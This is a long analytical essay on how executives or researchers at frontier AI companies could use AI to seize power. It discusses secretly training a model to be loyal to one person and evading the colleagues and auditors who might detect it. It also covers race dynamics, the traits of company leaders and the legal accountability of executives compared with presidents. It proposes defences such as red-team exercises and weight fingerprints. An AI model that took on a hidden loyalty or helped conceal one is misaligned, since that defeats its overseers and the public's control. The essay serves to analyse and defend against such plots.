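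This ranking is only loosely about seizing power, because it also covers sabotage. A foreign state has good reasons to damage an American model even if it has no hope of ruling America. The categories also overlap, since a foreign intelligence service might recruit a researcher.

In a note to his story, Kastner asks whether one person or a small group is more likely to take over. Several conspirators can reach more of the company's systems, and fewer colleagues are left to report them. But powerful AI may make human allies unnecessary. He adds that many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like takeovers by one person, even if that person used helpers who knew little of the plan.

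Kastner has in mind groups that form around the chief executive, which might include the heads of security and alignment, or a team of devoted junior staff. Researchers plotting without the chief executive would have the extra problem of agreeing on whom the model should obey. If five of them planned to share control, whoever ran the final training could make the model loyal only to himself, and the other four might not be able to tell.

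Engineers have kept a comparable secret for years. From 2006, Volkswagen's engineers developed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and cut its pollution only then. The software was in about 11 million cars by the time the company admitted this in September 2015, after outside researchers had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Managers who knew about the software had a reason to keep quiet, because it helped Volkswagen sell cars. Researchers helping their chief executive might also be able to rely on managers to keep quiet, but researchers plotting against their own employer could not expect that.

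### Changes to Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users noticed that the instructions for xAI's model Grok told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had got around its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The company promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review.

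If xAI's accounts are accurate, one employee could change the political answers of a widely used model with a few lines of text. But outsiders can't check who made the changes or on whose orders, so an executive could order such a change and blame an employee, or be suspected of ordering one that an employee made alone. Some people suspected that Musk was involved because he had often spoken about violence against white South African farmers, though no public evidence shows that he ordered either change.

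That July, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on subjects such as the war in Gaza. Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so. He thought the model had probably inferred that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions. So this deference to an owner may have arisen without any researcher or executive intending it.

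None of these episodes came close to a seizure of power. In the first two, someone had changed the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. Such a change is far easier to find and reverse than a loyalty trained into the model's weights. In the third, users could see Grok's searches, which a model built to serve Musk secretly would have hidden.

### The recording device at OpenAI

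On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras had recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use it. According to the FBI, a camera installed after the discovery filmed him checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

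Alfozan, who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to Ifeng's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January.

It is unclear what the recordings were for. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, and CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage. In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026),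 his lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

Even if the charge is true, the case is about eavesdropping on executives, and nothing public suggests that anyone tried to alter a model or take power. It does illustrate a difference in position, since an engineer would need a hidden microphone to hear conversations that a chief executive could join. OpenAI found the device within days of its installation because it was a physical object in a room. A few altered training examples among millions would be much harder to find.

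### How automation could shift the danger

Automating AI research could shift the danger from researchers towards executives. Once AI does the research, the chief executive would no longer need anyone's technical skill. The company could then withdraw its researchers' access to the best models, as Forethought expects, which would prevent them from tampering with those models.

But AI can also let a few researchers do the work of many. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. The post is about attacks on digital infrastructure, but the same reasoning applies to planting a loyalty in a model, which two researchers with strong AI might manage when it would otherwise take 20.

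AI that still makes mistakes probably helps researchers more than executives. In 2026 OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks. A researcher could notice that an agent had botched the hidden training and fix the mistake. A chief executive without technical knowledge might not notice until someone else did.

The number of people in each role also matters, because a company has one chief executive but many researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chief executive has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to plant a secret loyalty, and that each researcher independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to.

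| Researchers who can alter the model | Researchers a plot needs | Chance that enough are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 200 |

As long as a plot needs three researchers, the chief executive is by far the greater danger. If AI lets one researcher carry out the plot alone, the company is about five times as likely to have a willing researcher as a willing chief executive. The two dangers would then be equal only if the chief executive were five times as likely to succeed as the researcher, and his authority might well give him that advantage. If the company then cuts the number of researchers with access from 50 to five, it is half as likely to have a willing researcher as a willing chief executive.

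The probabilities are invented, and willing researchers might seek each other out, which would make the first row too low. But the example suggests that automation could increase the danger from researchers before reducing it. How long the increased danger lasts depends on how soon a company withdraws researchers' access once AI can do their work.

### Safeguards that miss one group

Companies mostly design their security against employees and outsiders. Background checks, limits on access and reviews of unusual activity make it harder for a small group of researchers to carry out a plot, but they do much less to stop a chief executive who can grant himself an exception or choose who reads the reports. Davidson suggests keeping the training and testing teams apart, but this has the same weakness because both teams ultimately work for the chief executive.

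An independent board is a better safeguard against a chief executive, whom it can dismiss, than against researchers whose work it never sees. Whistleblower laws also matter more when the chief executive is the one plotting, because an employee who discovers a colleague's plot can normally report it to a manager who will welcome the information.

Some safeguards against researchers seizing power make it easier for a chief executive to do so. If a company lets only five people alter its best model, fewer people can betray it, but there are also fewer witnesses if the chief executive recruits one of the five. Forethought therefore wants employees from several teams, as well as outside auditors, to have access to the AI systems that are best at AI research. To guard against misuse, it would have companies record how the systems are used and require more people to approve projects that use a lot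 of computing power.

Other measures work against both groups, provided that the chief executive can't switch them off. One is to compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If anyone later altered the weights, they would no longer match the fingerprint. This wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted during training, so the company would also need training records that neither researchers nor executives could edit.

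### How to find out which is the greater danger

Forethought recommends that companies have a team try to obtain an unrestricted model and plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. A company could run this exercise twice to compare researchers with executives. The team would first have only the permissions of a few ordinary researchers. It would then have the help of the chief executive, who would pass its instructions as orders to staff who didn't know about the exercise. An outside body would record how far each attempt got, who noticed and whether anyone refused.

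The results would show a dishonest chief executive which safeguards fail, so the outside body should keep the details from him until the company has fixed those safeguards. It should also repeat the exercise as AI takes over more of the research. If the researchers' version began to succeed with one person instead of three, the company would need to monitor its researchers more closely. That would not help if the chief executive's version succeeded because nobody was left to question his orders.

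The exercise would measure means and opportunity, but it couldn't show how many researchers would ever want to seize power, or whether the kind of person who becomes a chief executive is more likely to want it.

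## Whether the race selects risk-tolerant or power-seeking leaders

Some people think that competition puts the wrong kind of person in charge of frontier AI companies. They argue that the people who start and run AI companies differ in how much risk they accept and how much control they want, and that a race rewards those who accept more risk and want more control. If so, the leaders of the top companies will be more tolerant of risk and want more control than the larger group who entered the field, even if nobody's character changed.

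Pillay reported in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* that Musk in early 2025 put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20 percent. According to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Amodei thinks the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation is between 10 and 25 percent. Many people who believed such numbers would refuse to build the technology, so those who built it anyway were probably unusual from the start. They may also have thought that someone worse would build it if they didn't.

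The second premise is less certain. OpenAI took the lead in public attention by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, while Google, which had a similar chatbot, hesitated partly out of concern for its reputation. But Anthropic held back an early version of Claude that year and still became one of the leading companies. The AI race also did not select every leader. Pichai and Zuckerberg were already in charge of Google and Meta, which funded their AI work with profits from older businesses. That leaves too few cases for a statistical test.

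### From boldness to a wish for power

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the selection could be. Of 1,000 founders, 200 are bold. Ten percent of the bold founders reach the front of the race, but only 2 percent of the others do. The leading group then has 20 bold founders and 16 others, so about 56 percent of it is bold, compared with 20 percent of all founders.

The bold founders may be more likely to succeed exceptionally even if they are no better at running companies. If their results have the same average as other founders' but vary 1.5 times as much, about 9 percent of them will do exceptionally well (at least two of the other founders' standard deviations above average), compared with about 2 percent of the others. About 9 percent of the bold founders will also do exceptionally badly, but few people will hear about them.

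But boldness is different from wanting to rule. Suppose that 10 percent of the bold founders and 5 percent of the others would take over a country if they could. Would-be rulers would then make up 6 percent of the original 1,000 founders and about 8 percent, on average, of those at the front. So a race can nearly triple the share of risk-takers but only slightly raise the share of would-be rulers, unless wanting control itself helps people win.

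Selection would be much stronger at the moment of a coup, because only people willing to seize power would try. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that such people are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). This is a reason to expect a successful plotter to rule badly, but it doesn't make an attempt more likely.

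### How a race changes people who are not bold

Competition could also make cautious leaders take risks, even if it doesn't select for risk-tolerant ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

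A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But with n equal teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

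The next table uses μ = 1 and adds the case in which every team knows every other team's capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Every team in the model has the same preferences, and none wants to rule anyone. The danger rises when teams have more rivals, dislike them more or know more about them. Reckless behaviour by the leading companies is therefore weak evidence that the race has selected reckless leaders. *The AGI race and existential risk*, which uses a different model, finds that if the market is large enough, companies race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

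Real companies behave somewhat like this. Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, told Pillay that AI teams had several times had to cut corners to launch before a competitor. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, September 2026) described OpenAI asking for a slowdown while it was still racing.

The two explanations have different remedies. If the race selects bold people, a board could reduce the danger by choosing a more cautious chief executive. If the race changes how anyone would behave, the new chief executive would soon face the same pressure, and reducing the number of rivals or the hostility between them would help more. The model covers accidents, but haste also matters for a seizure of power, because dropping a second reviewer to save time makes a plot easier, whoever leads the company.

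### Research on chief executives

Studies of ordinary companies offer some evidence that leaders differ from other people. In *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013) surveyed more than 1,000 American chief executives and found them much more tolerant of risk than the general public.

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They estimated narcissism from signs such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and how often he said "I" in interviews. The more narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results varied more but were no better or worse on average. This kind of variation can make bold founders more common among the leaders of a race, even if boldness doesn't improve average results.

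Psychopathic tendencies and narcissism are only weakly linked to becoming a leader. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and emerging as a leader, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 for narcissism, and narcissists' greater extraversion could explain it. Neither trait correlated much with how effective a leader was.

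Weak correlations can matter more at the extremes. Running a frontier AI company might be a one-in-a-million achievement. If the same correlations held that far up, and everything followed a bell curve, people at that level would on average be at about the 64th percentile for psychopathic tendencies and the 79th for narcissism. About 2.4 percent of them would be in the top 1 percent for psychopathic tendencies, which is more than double the usual rate but still a small minority.

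It is doubtful that the correlations hold that far up. Many of the studies behind them used questionnaires and sampled students or middle managers, and no published study has tested the leaders of frontier AI companies. IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by dark personalities* argues that research on dark traits in chief executives raises huge concerns about who is making decisions about AI. That is a fair argument for limiting what any chief executive can do alone, but averages across thousands of managers are almost useless for judging a particular one.

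Founders' desire for control may even hold them back. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that each extra level of founder control, such as keeping the top job or control of the board, was associated with a valuation 17 to 22 percent lower. Founders who need outside money usually have to give up control to get it, and frontier AI needs more money than almost any other business. But investors are sometimes so eager to invest that they accept the founders' terms, and several AI founders have kept voting control this way.

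Politics probably selects for wanting power more directly than the AI race does, since nobody becomes president without seeking office. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. The research on executives does not show that company leaders are more likely than heads of government to have such traits.

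### The emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's early emails, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, show how someone can join a race out of fear. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, Hassabis's company, the year before. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015.

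By September 2017, OpenAI's founders needed far more money and were negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Sutskever then wrote to Musk and Altman. He told Musk, in a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they both feared Hassabis could create one. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI connected to his political goals.

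The negotiations collapsed, and Musk left the board in 2018. Amodei and several colleagues, who disagreed with OpenAI's direction, later left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. An effort to stop one company from controlling AI had helped to produce three more competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

In the race model, someone who thinks a rival's victory would mean dictatorship has an enmity of about 1, and every new company adds a team. Both make the race more dangerous, even if everyone in it wants to prevent tyranny. OpenAI was founded to make it harder for any one company to dominate, and adding companies does have that effect. The fear behind its founding was reasonable, but it also made the race more dangerous.

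The emails are weaker evidence about anyone's character, because even people who had worked together for nearly two years couldn't tell whether a colleague wanted control out of fear or ambition.

### Caution that pays

A race can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in it and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

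If good researchers prefer careful companies, reckless ones will find it harder to hire them. But a leader who only wanted to win would then have a reason to look careful, and departures of safety-minded staff suggest that companies aren't always as careful as recruits hoped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too.

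Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. But a rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposes it.

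Lichtenberg reported in October that Anthropic's seven founders have also each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledges are strong evidence against simple greed but weaker evidence against a wish for power, because the founders can give the shares away without losing their special vote. A founder with $20 billion would also still have $4 billion, and would gain some influence by choosing who receives the other $16 billion.

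### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Someone determined to rule through superintelligence would have little reason to want such limits, at least for himself.

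They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist had put it forward the week before. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A leader could support the idea without giving up much and hope that his rivals obeyed it more faithfully than he did.

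OpenAI also has a business reason to want shared limits. It said that pausing its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and a common rule would hold its competitors back equally. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power, so the company was asking to slow the race without ending it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores for pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. He had three objections to relying on it, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises:

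- Loss misses what models learn later, from graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- A limit would push companies towards more of the later training, which Kaplan thinks is likelier to produce misaligned models.

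He suggested also tracking models' overall ability, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last measure matters most for a seizure of power, because it could warn outsiders that one company was about to get far ahead of the others. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work outside both companies, agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that perplexity limits would be good but that companies could game them, and they prefer other ways to slow down.

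Kaplan's reply can also be read as self-interest, since a company may prefer measures on which it expects to do well. But his measures would also restrain Anthropic, whose Fable 5.2 had set a record for overall ability the month before. In the race model, teams that know each other's strength take more risks, so publishing scores could make the race worse if no agreement followed. Yet companies can hardly agree on a limit without those scores.

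Each of these gestures is evidence that a leader isn't power-seeking only to the extent that power-seeking leaders are less likely than others to make it. If 10 percent of leaders were power-seeking, and 80 percent of them would pledge their equity, compared with 90 percent of other leaders, a pledge would lower the chance that a leader is power-seeking only from 10 percent to 9 percent. If 5 percent of power-seeking leaders and 50 percent of the others would give an outside body the authority to halt their training runs, doing so would lower the chance from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply offered to give an outside body that authority.

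## How far the law reaches executives compared with heads of government

A chief executive who gives no outside body authority over his company is still subject to the law. Police can search his offices, prosecutors can charge him at any time, and he can't fire them. A US president is much harder to investigate, remove or punish. But the law can do little about an executive whose first steps are legal, and a friendly president can pardon his federal crimes.

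| Stage | US president | Chief executive of an American AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Federal prosecutors can demand evidence, but the president can have them dismissed | Police can search if a judge finds probable cause of a crime |
| Removal | A majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate | The board, unless he controls it |
| Prosecution | No federal charges while in office, and none afterwards for many official acts | Federal or state charges at any time |
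| Punishment | Prison for crimes outside his immunity | Prison, and fines or damages that his company or its insurers often pay |

### Charging or removing a president in office

The Justice Department's *A Sitting President's Amenability to Indictment and Criminal Prosecution* (2000) reaffirmed a 1973 conclusion that a criminal case would unconstitutionally keep a sitting president from doing his job. All other federal civil officers, including the vice president, can face charges while in office. The opinion doesn't consider state charges. A Lawfare article disputes that the policy is as clear or long-standing as people assume, but federal prosecutors have followed it.

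Prosecutors can still investigate a president. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations, and he resigned about two weeks later. But federal prosecutors ultimately work for the president. In 1973 Nixon had the first Watergate special prosecutor fired, although a public outcry forced him to accept another.

Congress can impeach and remove a president, but it has never removed one. Conviction takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a president who keeps the support of just over a third of senators can stay in office whatever the House does. By January 2021 the House had impeached 20 people, three of them presidents, and the Senate had convicted eight, all of them judges (Congressional Research Service, 2021). In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump at his second trial, ten too few. In September 2026 the House blocked another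 attempt to impeach him (Ferris, 2026, *Thomas Massie pushes surprise impeachment vote of Pete Hegseth*). After the November elections Jamie Raskin, who was in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, was considering impeachment, but his party's leaders said that affordability came first (Barker, 2026, *Poised to head the House Judiciary Committee, Raskin considers impeaching Trump*).

### Charging a president who has left

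In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024), the justices considered whether a former president could face trial for trying to overturn an election. They set out three rules:

- A president can never face charges for using powers that belong to him alone, such as granting pardons or dismissing senior officials.
- For other official acts he has at least a presumption of immunity. Prosecutors must show that the charges would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority, a test that Just Security's *The Supreme Court’s “Presumptive Immunity” Standard* finds baffling.
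- He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

Courts cannot consider a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official. So the Court held Trump absolutely immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials, even though prosecutors alleged that he wanted them to open sham investigations.

It is unclear what this would mean for a president who used AI-controlled forces to stay in power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024) warned in her dissent that even a president who organised a military coup would be immune. Another article in Lawfare argues that the majority opinion doesn't protect truly heinous acts. A court would probably have to decide whether sending the army against Congress was so plainly beyond the president's authority that it wasn't an official act.

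No court decided that question in Trump's own case. After he won the 2024 election, the prosecutors dropped the charges because Justice Department policy bars prosecuting a sitting president.

The ruling may not change how presidents behave as much as critics fear. *How important is presidential immunity* (2025) argues that the threat of prosecution never deterred presidents much. *The Relative Insignificance of the Immunity Holding in Trump v. United States* (Goldsmith, 2024) argues that the Court's broad account of the president's exclusive powers matters more than the immunity. If Goldsmith is right, the ruling could also affect who controls government AI, because a president might argue that Congress can't limit his control over AI systems that do the work of officials he could have dismissed.

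### Leaders of other countries

Other heads of government are often easier to remove or charge. A parliament can usually dismiss a prime minister by a simple majority. Benjamin Netanyahu went on trial for corruption in 2020 while he was Israel's prime minister. South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from most charges, but not insurrection or treason.

Prosecutors used that exception against Yoon. A court sentenced him to life in prison for rebellion, and he has appealed. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The guards blocked investigators for almost two weeks in January 2025 but let them through on a second attempt.

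Courts have punished other leaders who tried to seize power. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. Two months later a Peruvian court sentenced Pedro Castillo to more than 11 years for trying to dissolve Congress in 2022.

All three attempts failed, but Fujimori's self-coup in Peru succeeded, and he governed for another eight years. A court convicted him of killings and kidnappings in 2009, long after he had lost power.

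International law normally bars foreign courts from trying a sitting head of state or government, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2002. The International Criminal Court doesn't recognise this immunity, but it tries only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A coup is not one of these crimes unless the plotters also commit atrocities. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the court.

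Executives have no such protection abroad. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris as part of an investigation into crimes committed through the service.

### What prosecutors could charge an executive with

Several serious federal crimes could apply to an executive's attempt to seize power, but the laws written for AI companies carry only fines.

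| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seditious conspiracy | Two or more people agreeing to overthrow the government or oppose its authority by force | 20 years in prison |
| Wire fraud | Using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property | Usually 20 years |
| Export controls | Deliberately sending controlled technology abroad without a licence | 20 years and $1 million per violation |
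| California's SB 53 | Breaches of duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breaches of duties such as assessing serious risks | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

AI could make it easier for an executive to plan to seize power without committing seditious conspiracy. The crime requires at least two people, and an AI system isn't legally a person, so an executive who planned everything only with AI might not have conspired with anyone. Prosecutors could still charge him with insurrection or treason once he used force, but by then it might be too late to arrest him.

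The state fines are tiny for the largest companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so a $1 million fine equals roughly 80 seconds of its revenue. The maximum European fine would be about $12 billion, which its board could not ignore. But all three AI laws fine the company, so even $12 billion might not deter an executive who expected to control a country.

Prosecutors have sent powerful executives to prison for ordinary crimes. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the largest political donors in the United States in 2022. Police arrested him a month after his company collapsed that November, and he later received a 25-year sentence for fraud. His donations didn't protect him from prosecution, but by then he had lost his company and his money. An executive whose company was still successful would have much more to offer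 politicians.

### Who can take an executive to court

Shareholders and state officials can sue even if prosecutors do nothing. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that warns them of serious legal risks, and must respond to its warnings. In 2019 the state's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no such system for food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to senior managers. Shareholders might be able to bring a similar claim against an AI company's board if it never asked who could retrain the company's best model.

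These cases usually come after the harm, and they take years. Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders agreed in 2025 to a $190 million settlement over users' privacy, about seven years after the first lawsuits. The money in such cases normally goes to the company. If a plot had made the company richer, its shareholders might struggle to show any loss. They can demand some internal records before suing, but Delaware narrowed that right in 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas, where a listed company can require shareholders to own as much as 3 percent of its shares before bringing this kind of suit.

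State attorneys general can also hold a company to its charitable purpose, if it has one. This normally falls to them because the intended beneficiary is the public. Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose himself as an early donor, accusing the company, Altman and Brockman of betraying its mission for profit.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims. The jury also didn't have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer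 reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

*Musk v. OpenAI* shows that a donor can get a case to a jury, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. It also shows how fragile private enforcement is, since Musk was a competitor with his own reasons to sue and few other donors could have paid for the case. California's attorney general, who declined to join Musk, generally has ten years to bring such a claim. The conditions the attorneys general set in 2025 also give them more specific promises to enforce than the early emails and conversations Musk relied on.

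### Whether the early steps are illegal

An executive could use an unreleased model to plan his lobbying, write his speeches and predict how each senator would vote, and none of this would normally be a crime. Federal law bans companies from contributing to a candidate's campaign, and giving a campaign free use of the model could count as a contribution. But since the *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, a company can spend as much as it likes to support a candidate if it doesn't coordinate with the campaign, and it could probably use its own model to do so.

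Changing whom a model obeys is also hard to prosecute at first. An executive who sold the army a model and lied about whom it obeyed would be committing fraud, and one who used it to break into a ministry's systems would be breaking laws against hacking. But if he only trained an internal model to favour him, a prosecutor might not find any law that he had broken. If the board found out, it could object that he was misusing the company's property.

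The EU's AI Act goes a little further by banning AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, with fines of up to 7 percent of revenue. But it would do little to protect Americans if an American company manipulated them in the United States.

This gap in the law also protects the executive from investigators. A judge can issue a search warrant only if there is probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If planting the loyalty isn't a crime, the police may not be able to get a warrant until he uses it.

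A president who openly ordered loyal AI for the government could claim lawful authority to do so, but anyone the order harmed could challenge it in court.

### How a pardon could protect both

The president's power to pardon could remove much of the legal risk from an alliance with an executive. A president can't pardon a crime before someone commits it, but he can promise to pardon it afterward. He can also grant the pardon before any charges are filed, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974.

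Trump has granted clemency for both kinds of crime that matter here, sedition and corporate fraud. On his first day back in office, he freed Oath Keepers leader Stewart Rhodes, who was serving 18 years for seditious conspiracy over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Two months later he pardoned Trevor Milton, founder of the truck company Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of defrauding investors. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to Trump's election effort. The donation may not have been the reason for the pardon, but an executive considering a crime would notice the pattern.

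The Supreme Court treats pardoning as a power that belongs to the president alone, so Congress can't restrict it. The Court left open the possibility of prosecuting a president who sold a pardon, but it limited the evidence prosecutors could use.

A presidential pardon can't stop an impeachment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Impeachment* explains. It also doesn't cover state crimes, civil lawsuits or charges abroad, so California could charge an executive with fraud or hacking under its own laws even if the president had pardoned him. But if the evidence was in a Texas data centre, California's police would need help from Texas or from the federal government that was protecting him.

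Executives are more accountable than presidents when they act against the government. An executive who acts with the president may face little more federal legal risk than the president does, because the president can pardon the executive and the pardon remains valid after the president leaves office.

### Why an early search matters more than a long sentence

Punishment deters a plotter only if he thinks he may fail. Suppose an executive believes that ruling a country would be twice as good as life in prison would be bad. On average, he would gain from any attempt with more than a one in three chance of success. If his chance were 90 percent, prison would have to be 18 times as bad to deter him, and legislatures cannot lengthen a life sentence. But if early searches cut his chance to 30 percent, the existing sentence would deter him.

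The same is true of a president, so the immunity ruling matters less in a coup than in ordinary corruption. A president who expects to control the courts afterwards has little reason to care what they would otherwise do to him.

A judge can grant a temporary order within hours, before any trial, if someone shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, and a judge ruled against him three weeks later. The Supreme Court agreed on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, and Truman gave the mills back at once. A delay of that length could be far too long during an intelligence explosion.

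If Truman had tried to keep the steel mills he had seized in defiance of the Supreme Court, his officials and soldiers would probably have refused to help. A company executive whose AI systems obeyed only him could ignore such an order until someone disconnected them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

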